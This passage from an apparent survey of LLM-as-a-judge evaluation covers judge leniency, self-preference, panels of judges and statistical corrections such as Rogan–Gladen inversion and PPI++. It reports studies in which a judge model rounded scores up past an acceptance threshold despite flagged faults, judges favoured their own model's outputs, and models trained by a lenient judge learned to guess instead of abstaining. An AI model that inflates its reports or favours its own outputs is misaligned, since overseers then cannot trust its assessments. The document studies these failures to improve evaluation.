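The evidence for leniency is more consistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 366 buggy Python programs in the AICET test. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the 14 models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and 26% of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges.

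Overall accuracy hides the low specificity. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right about 91% of the time on this feedback, which is slightly less often than a judge that passed everything (92.5%).

Judges can also be too lenient with agents that carry out tasks on a computer, because the agent often reports that it has finished. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of which people had labelled as failures. The judges accepted failed runs as successes far more often than they rejected successful ones, and relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

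In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four small open models tended to overrate passages in search evaluation. When labelling passages as relevant or not, the models gave 19 to 45% a higher label than human assessors had, and 2 to 11% a lower one. On a four-level scale, they overrated 45 to 67% and underrated 5 to 12%. When they overrated irrelevant passages, they mostly marked them as somewhat relevant rather than perfectly relevant.

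These percentages are shares of all passages, and a judge cannot underrate a passage whose correct label is already the lowest. If most passages are irrelevant, even a judge that errs at random will overrate more often than it underrates. Yu and colleagues do show that a judge's confidence doesn't help identify its errors. On one collection, Gemma 3 4B gave its label an average probability of 0.989 when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 0.987 when it correctly called one relevant.

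### How leniency shrinks a gap

If a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, the pass-rate formula gives scores ranging from 75% for a candidate that gets nothing right to 96% for one that gets everything right. A candidate with a true pass rate of 70% scores 89.7% and one with a true rate of 50% scores 85.5%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points.

Small gaps take more data to detect. If the labels are correct and the two candidates have separate samples, a 20-point gap reaches twice its standard error at about 46 outputs per candidate. With the lenient judge, it takes about 490 outputs per candidate to reach that threshold for the same two candidates.

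When scores are compressed, a smaller error on outputs like the judge's own can also reverse the ranking. If the judge's specificity is 25% for the better candidate but 15% for the worse one, the worse one scores 90.5% and ranks higher.

A stricter judge can be more useful even if it fails more good work. Of the judges Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). At those rates, the two candidates would score 72.6% and 65.2%, a gap of about 7.5 points.

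### When guessing beats "I don't know"

A lenient judge can favour guessing even if it is not biased against abstaining. Suppose an evaluation gives 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and half a point for "I don't know". With a perfect judge, guessing scores better than abstaining only if the guess is right more than half the time. A judge with a specificity of 25% accepts three out of four wrong answers, so a wrong answer gets 0.75 points on average and guessing always scores better than abstaining.

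In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used this scoring to train two small models to answer factual questions or abstain. At its default setting, a Qwen 3.5 9B judge accepted 70 to 80% of the models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. The Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key set the reward.

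Making the judge stricter caused a different problem. When Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained Llama model then said "I don't know" for 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused ones right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". An evaluator who raises a judge's threshold needs to check which correct answers it now rejects in each category.

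### Scores that crowd near the top

Lenient judges using a numerical scale give high scores that differ little. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, one at a time and without a reference answer. The preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but judges such as Qwen 2.5 gave even the rejected ones an average of 7 to 8.

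This led to many ties. On a 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. On a 10-point scale, the figures were 61.2% and 27.1%. The high averages don't prove leniency, since a rejected response may be good and have lost narrowly, but the ties are a problem for ranking either way.

We can recover some of the lost detail from the judge's probabilities for each score. Suppose two responses both get an 8. For one, the judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, an average of 8.4. For the other, it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 7, an average of 7.6. Girrbach and colleagues found that these averages generally matched or beat ordinary scores at picking the better response, although the method failed for one judge that didn't follow the prompt.

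A judge model may give similar scores to answers of different quality even when it has a reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it marked several models' written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It scored every answer higher than the human committee did. It gave 90 points to Claude and 85 to Bielik, a model whose work was much worse, and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee listed. The evidence covers only a handful of exam papers and one older judge model.

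### Judges that are not lenient

Some model judges are stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with human verdicts. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, giving a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It tended to fail answers that were correct but left out detail.

Current judges also differ in leniency on the same task. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), five judges scored 302 responses that human experts had also scored. On average, Qwen Plus was too generous by 6.6 points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3 and Grok 4.3 by 2.0, while GPT-5.4 was too strict by 1.1. Most of the criteria described faults, so being generous mostly meant missing errors. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer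 Support Skills* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on all five dimensions. Evaluators therefore have to measure leniency for each judge and task.

An accurate average doesn't rule out bias in a judge. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini's marks for German legal solutions averaged within 0.01 points of those of blind human reviewers. But when its marks were compared with an expert's, it passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people and failed on those written by language models.

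### Overlooking a fault or forgiving it

Low specificity alone doesn't show that a judge is charitable. The judge may have missed the fault, which would be capability bias or general error. *Beyond Consensus* doesn't separate these causes.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a clearer case of a judge finding faults but scoring them too leniently. A model audited research packages in which the researchers had planted faults. It flagged one type of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends that the judge list its findings and a program calculate the verdict from them. That should correct lenient scores for faults the judge reports, but not for faults it misses.

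An evaluator can tell the two apart by reading the judge's reasons for a sample of wrongly passed outputs. Sometimes the criterion is at fault. For example, if the criterion only rules out false statements about a drug, an answer that never mentions the drug will pass.

### Is the judge more lenient with its own kind?

Most of these findings concern judges in general. They come from comparing judges with people, usually across several candidates, and don't isolate what happens when a judge evaluates its own output.

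Pombal and colleagues used a ratio to isolate self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly credited its own responses 54% more often than those of unrelated models. Gemma 3 4B did so 16% more often, Llama 4 Maverick did so 29% less often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear difference. Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points for faults.

The comparison between judges is a little unfair, because Maverick and Sonnet were two of the five judges whose majority vote set the standard, and GPT-5 was not one of the five. A judge that helps set the standard will seem less biased when measured against it.

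Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people didn't, one response fulfilled an inappropriate request and the other refused. The researchers think this explains part of the gap. I doubt this, because GPT-5.1 generally gave such compliance less credit than people did.

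*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) used GPT-5 mini both to write reports on sentencing bias and to grade them. The model's grades were 0.05 lower overall than people's, which is evidence against general leniency but not against self-preference. Testing for self-preference would require the same judge and the same people to grade another model's reports too.

### Paired tests for eager answers

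To test for a preference for eager responses, an evaluator needs items whose correct response is to hold back, each with a willing but wrong alternative. For example:

| Request | Correct response | Eager wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| "When did she win the prize?", with no name given | asks who is meant | picks someone and gives a year |
| "Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes?" | says that he won one | explains both |
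| Next week's lottery numbers | says that nobody can know them | gives six numbers |
| A phishing email aimed at a named colleague | refuses | writes it |
| A user insists that 7 × 8 is 54 | keeps to 56 | apologises and agrees |

A judge that always prefers refusals would pass this test, so the evaluator also needs items where a direct answer is right and the alternative is a needless refusal or question. Existing datasets can supply both kinds. *AbstentionBench* (2025) labels each question by whether abstaining is appropriate. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) has 575 ambiguous questions and 2,460 rewrites, each limited to one meaning. A clarifying question can be the right response to an ambiguous original, but its rewrites should get a direct answer, even though their subject and wording are nearly the same.

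The measure of bias is the difference between the judge's two error rates, as in these invented results:

| Judge | Prefers the eager wrong response | Prefers the needless refusal or question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 5% | +40 points |
| B | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 30% | −25 points |

Judge A favours eagerness, judge C favours caution, and judge B is often wrong but leans neither way. The comparison assumes that both sets of items are about equally hard. People's error rates on the same items can help check this.

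The evaluator should keep results for ethical refusals, technical refusals, clarifying questions and corrections separate, because Pasch's judges treated ethical and technical refusals differently. Adding an apology to some of the eager responses shows whether the judge accepts a response that only looks like a refusal. To check whether the judge makes more errors on outputs like its own, the evaluator can compare its judgments of eager responses from its own model and from an unrelated one.

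### Separating behaviour, criteria and usefulness

For many of these items, the judge can report whether the candidate refused, asked or answered, rather than decide which response is better. A program can then compare that report with the label. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect), but agreed so little on quality that the researchers dropped that measure.

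Refusals aren't always easy to identify. The two models that labelled refusals for Kireyev agreed on 89% of responses. The evaluator also has to decide how to count mixed responses. For example, *Knowing but Not Showing* counts a clarifying question followed by an answer as asking.

When the judge has to assess quality, it should score each criterion in its own prompt and overall usefulness in another. The evaluator can then take the outputs that fail a criterion according to gold labels and check whether the judge passes those it rated useful more often than the rest. If it passes them much more often, usefulness is probably affecting the criterion score, unless the faults in those outputs are also harder to spot.

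An evaluator can detect a judge's leniency only by scoring it on bad outputs separately from good ones, and needs enough bad outputs for a reliable estimate. At the 7.5% failure rate in *Beyond Consensus*, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 bad outputs, and an estimated specificity of 25% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 100 bad outputs, the standard error falls to about 4 points. Evaluators can add failures from older or weaker candidates, but those are often easier to spot, so the judge will look stricter than it is with a strong candidate's mistakes.

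## Choosing another judge and correcting the scores

An evaluator who suspects one of these biases can use the judge for fewer decisions, replace it, add other judges, or keep it and correct its scores. The table lists five remedies in the order it usually makes sense to try them.

| Remedy | Capability | Style | Confidence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program or answer key | removes it | removes it | removes it | removes it if the key covers refusals |
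| Human-written list of facts | removes most of it | reduces it | reduces it | stops padding from earning credit, but misses invented extras |
| Judge from another family | helps little among strong models | removes the judge's taste for its own prose | helps little | helps little |
| Panel of judges | removes errors that few judges share | dilutes individual tastes | helps little | helps little |
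| Correction from human labels | corrects the total | corrects the total | corrects the total | corrects the total |

### Programs and answer keys

A program that compares outputs with an answer key applies the same rule to every candidate. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a benchmark of cancer treatment decisions, scores nine models this way. Rerunning the program on the same outputs gives the same results, and no model grades itself or a competitor.

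Programs can also make mistakes. One that searches for "1932" wrongly accepts "it opened in 1931, not 1932" and wrongly rejects "nineteen thirty-two". A candidate can lose points just for unusual formatting, so the evaluator should read some passes and failures from each candidate. If formats vary a lot, a model can extract the final answer and a program can compare it with the key. The model can find the answer in the text without knowing whether it is right.

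A program can check only part of many outputs. In a reply to a patient, for example, it can check the dose while a judge assesses the explanation. Separate scores keep a pleasant explanation from hiding a wrong dose. The answer key also needs to mark questions where the right response is to refuse or ask for more information, because otherwise the program will reward guessing.

### Lists of required facts

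When no single answer is right, people can still decide what a good answer must contain. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts write the required facts, or nuggets, for each question and that the model only check whether each one appears. Dietz argues that models match facts to text very reliably, while people find the work tedious. People are better suited to deciding which facts are essential, which models do badly.

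For a question about tick bites, the list might require the answer to tell the reader to pull the tick out with fine tweezers, watch for a rash over the following weeks, and see a doctor if one appears. An answer with only the first two facts scores two out of three. Its headings and friendly tone don't add to the score, and the judge needs no medical knowledge. The judge may still recognise a fact more readily in familiar wording, which a style-swap test would reveal. The instructions should also specify whether a fact still counts if "probably" comes before it.

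Grading against a list of required facts doesn't penalize errors in the rest of the answer. An answer that also recommends smothering the tick in petroleum jelly, a folk remedy that doctors advise against, loses no points. The evaluator can add a list of claims that must not appear, but people can only list the errors they foresee. Separately checking the remaining claims against sources can catch more of them.

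Experts need time to write the lists, but how much depends on the number of questions, since the same list serves every candidate. A model could draft the lists with less expert time, but that would bring back the blind spots they are meant to remove, and Dietz claims the safeguard works only if the nuggets are not AI-generated. Asking experts to approve a model's draft is also risky, because they may approve it without checking it carefully. Dietz suggests that people take the first step and a model then extend their work. Keeping the lists secret also matters, since Crucible's scores rose sharply once it had the checklist.

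### A judge from another family

If the judge must assess quality itself, the easiest change is to choose a judge unrelated to the candidates. This removes the own-kind part of style bias, which *Who Judges Matters* measured at 6.7 points on average. It reduces capability bias much less among the strongest models, whose errors correlate about as much between companies as within one.

Changing a judge's prompt is not a substitute for using a different model. Hossain and colleagues prompted each of five small open models in two ways, to choose an answer directly or to rate both answers first. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Retraining with a different random seed doesn't help much either. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36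 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

When a ranking covers every major developer, there may be no good enough judge that is unrelated to all the candidates. Scoring each candidate only with judges from other families can be unfair, because the candidates then face different judges. Suppose judge X passes 10 points more of everyone's answers than judge Y does. If X scores Y's family and Y scores X's family, X's family loses 10 points relative to Y's because of the judges' leniency alone. It is better to compare each pair of candidates using one judge unrelated to both. Alternatively, the evaluator can have all judges score some unrelated candidates, estimate each judge's leniency from those scores, and subtract it.

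An unrelated judge with a specificity of 30% may distort a score more than a related one with a specificity of 80%, so the choice of judge should depend on error rates measured on outputs like those being scored.

### What a panel can and can't fix

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote or averaging. It works well against a bias that only one member has. If one of three judges scores a candidate 9 points too high and the other two are unbiased, their average is 3 points too high.

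In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers, then used a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus, the average of all ten. Before the adjustment, the models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' ratings to 56% above them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Some of that narrowing is built in, because the method trains the judges to agree. Better evidence is that, on 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human labels rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus keeps any bias that most of the judges share.

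Other studies found that panels add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the questions in the three datasets, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%.

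This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires labels. Qwen3 32B was the best judge on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average. A panel tends to beat its average member, but votes from weaker judges can make it less accurate than its best member. Kohli uses this distinction to explain why an earlier paper by Verga and colleagues found that panels helped.

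### Why agreement is weak evidence

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for panels, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Judges that share errors don't meet the independence condition.

Suppose three judges are each right about 90% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one answer in 1,000, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 cases. Suppose instead that all three misjudge the same 5% of answers and make their remaining errors independently. Each is still 90% accurate, but a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 17 cases. Adding more judges that misjudge the same 5% cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95%. The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.47, well within the range that Hossain and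 colleagues measured among frontier judges.

Kohli's results show the same pattern. On the first dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Some of the shortfall may reflect debatable labels, because a third of the questions were drawn from those people disagreed on most.

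Researchers often summarise this loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For Kohli's nine judges the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 2.6 (1 / 0.391). The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their own results show why:

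| Panel | Effective number on RewardBench | Average judge on RewardBench | Majority on RewardBench | Majority on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Those six and five small open models | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the highest majority-vote accuracy only on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, although the paper's introduction states the result without that limit. On RewardBench, the three strongest judges did better alone. The comparisons used 400 and 300 pairs, so chance could explain either difference.

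Even a very different kind of judge may share the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The paper then compared Jev's 84 most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on the same items. The three models gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 127 expected if the errors were independent. Each model repeated 80 or 81 of the 84 errors, so a majority of the three must have repeated at least 79. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, since the raters had also disagreed on most of those where the item had several raters. But across all the tests, no panel that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

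More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes haven't solved the problem. Kohli tried two, weighting judges by accuracy and using a standard method to estimate each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) chooses a different jury for each item by predicting which judges will be reliable. Its juries did worse where even the top-ranked judges struggled.

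Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is if the evaluator counts each verdict as a separate observation, so that ten judges assessing 100 questions produce 1,000 observations. Hossain and colleagues counted verdicts this way for many samples of 100 questions and found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of the samples. When they treated each question as one observation, the figure was 52%. The evaluator should therefore combine the votes on each question first, then calculate the uncertainty across questions.

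A panel of judges is worth the expense mainly when the evaluator can't tell which judge is best, or when every available judge is related to some candidate. If most judges prefer assertive, long or eager answers, a panel won't remove that preference.

### Inverting the pass rate

The last remedy keeps the judge and measures its errors. People label a sample of outputs, the judge scores the same sample, and the evaluator estimates its sensitivity and specificity. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the pass-rate formula and solving for it gives the correction:

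true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by J also divides any error in the numerator, so when J is 0.1, an error of 1 point becomes 10 points.

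In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to win rates from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six candidates. Their confidence intervals also include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which an ordinary interval around the judge's score leaves out.

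The correction covers all four biases, because sensitivity and specificity account for every wrong verdict, whatever its cause. But it corrects only the overall score and doesn't show which unlabelled outputs the judge got wrong, so it can't help a system that revises its work after each verdict. It also assumes the human labels are correct. If labellers prefer assertive answers, the corrected score will reflect that preference, so labellers need to see the evidence and, where possible, the correct answer.

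### A separate calibration for each candidate

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every candidate. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if those rates depend only on whether an output is right. A circular judge violates this assumption because its error rates also depend on which candidate wrote the output.

In this invented example, the judge is more generous to candidate A.

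| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 90% |
| Specificity | 60% | 85% |
| Judge's score | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Corrected with shared rates (94% and 72.5%) | 79.8% | 65.8% |
| Corrected with each candidate's own rates | 70% | 75% |

The shared correction leaves the candidates in the wrong order and widens A's false lead from 9 points to 14. This always happens with an imperfect judge, because a shared correction only divides the judged gap by J, which is between 0 and 1. The gap grows but keeps its sign, so a shared correction can't repair a wrong ranking.

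Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They saw each candidate's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right option. A shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Gemma 3 were a new model with no labels yet. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge:

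| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The Gemma judge also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so favouritism towards a model family doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps Gemma 3 wrote less reasoning, which left the judges little to assess once the answer letter was removed.

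Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead. With a judge this poor, that method relies almost entirely on the labelled sample, which probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each candidate and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a calibration, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the true gap between the candidates was 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. J can also be equal when the judge makes opposite errors on the two candidates. A judge with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%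 for one candidate, and the reverse for another, has a J of 0.58 for both, so the evaluator should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error without calculating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of candidate A's outputs and pass 71%, while the judge passes 82% of them. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 11 points too high. The judge passes 80.6% of the thousands of unlabelled outputs, and subtracting 11 points gives a corrected estimate of 69.6%.

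A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

The human labels provide the initial estimate, and the judge's verdicts correct it if the labelled sample was easier or harder than the rest. The weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. For candidate A, λ would be about 0.78, giving 71 + 0.78 × (80.6 − 82) = 69.9%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the human result is unchanged, so a bad judge distorts the estimate far less than in the inversion formula.

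This method requires a random sample of the candidate's own outputs. If the evaluator adds extra failures to the labelled set to measure specificity, the sample no longer represents the candidate, and the estimate is biased unless the evaluator reweights the sample. Inversion still works if the added failures are as hard to spot as the candidate's own. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, inversion was the only method compared that stayed unbiased when the labelled set and the test set had different shares of correct outputs.

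Both methods need new labels for each new candidate. Adding a new judge takes less work, because the evaluator can run it on outputs that people have already labelled.

### How many labels a judge saves

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but the case is unusually favourable. The judge has a specificity of 70% and passes 30% of outputs, which is what it would pass if every output were bad. The estimated share of good outputs is therefore zero, and the interval is cut off there. If the same judge, with a sensitivity of 90%, passed 70% of outputs, their large-sample formula would give an interval about 16 points wide with 200 labels. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 540 labels.

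With few labels, ignoring the judge can be better than inverting its score. Lee and colleagues compared inversion with using the same number of labels alone. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, inversion can be more precise only if both are at least about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, including Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

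The number of labels needed to compare candidates A and B depends heavily on the method. The table shows how many labels per candidate make B's true 5-point lead twice its standard error, assuming separate random samples and a very large number of judged outputs.

| Method | Labels per candidate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 640 |
| Inversion with separate error rates | about 690 |
| PPI++ | about 330 |

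Labelling both candidates' answers to the same questions usually reduces these numbers, since some questions are hard for both.

When testing a new frontier model, saving about half of the human labels is close to the most an evaluator can expect. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. It then proves that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. Each label is then worth at most two, because a strong candidate makes few errors and a weaker judge's objections to its answers are often wrong.

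On MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below that limit except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than answering, or where a specialised judge is better at its task than the candidate is at answering. In those cases, a few hundred labels combined with the judge's scores may work as well as a much larger set of labels alone.

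Even without labels, the evaluator can test how much a ranking depends on assumptions about the judge. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this by specifying a range of plausible judge quality and carrying that uncertainty into the ranking. Rankings based only on model judges held up on many of its datasets but not all. Suppose the evaluator believes the judge's sensitivity is between 90% and 98% and its specificity is between 60% and 85%, and that both may differ between candidates A and B. Scores of 80.6% and 71.3% are then compatible with either candidate being better.

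### What to disclose about the judge

Many reports give only the judge's rate of agreement with people, which tells readers less than it seems to. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one candidate by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further information, it can reliably rank only candidates that are more than 20 points apart. Fiedler proposes a checklist for the statistics, and a report on a possibly circular evaluation should add the judge's history. Together they call for the following:

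- the judge's exact model version, settings and prompt, the date of the run, and everything the judge saw besides the output;
- its relation to each candidate, including shared families, training data and any use as a filter or reranker, and which of these the evaluator couldn't find out;
- the raw score beside the corrected one, with the name of the correction method;
- how the evaluator sampled outputs for labelling, who labelled them, what the labellers could see and how often they agreed;
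- the number of good and bad outputs labelled for each candidate;
- sensitivity and specificity for each candidate, with intervals, and the difference in J between the candidates;
- whether the candidates share a calibration, and the evidence that justifies it;
- what the intervals cover, such as the choice of questions, the labels and repeated runs of the judge;
- for a panel, each judge's separate results, the voting rule and the correlation between their errors;
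- the results of any tests for the four biases, and which ones nobody ran.

If J is low or differs a lot between candidates, Fiedler advises weakening the claim and warns against choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

The main statement for candidates A and B could read: "The judge comes from the same family as A. It passed 80.6% of A's outputs and 71.3% of B's. Two experts labelled a random sample of 400 outputs from each candidate without knowing which candidate wrote them. The judge's specificity was 60% for A and 85% for B, so we calibrated each candidate's pass rate separately with PPI++. The corrected rates are 70% for A and 75% for B, so B leads by 5 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.4)."
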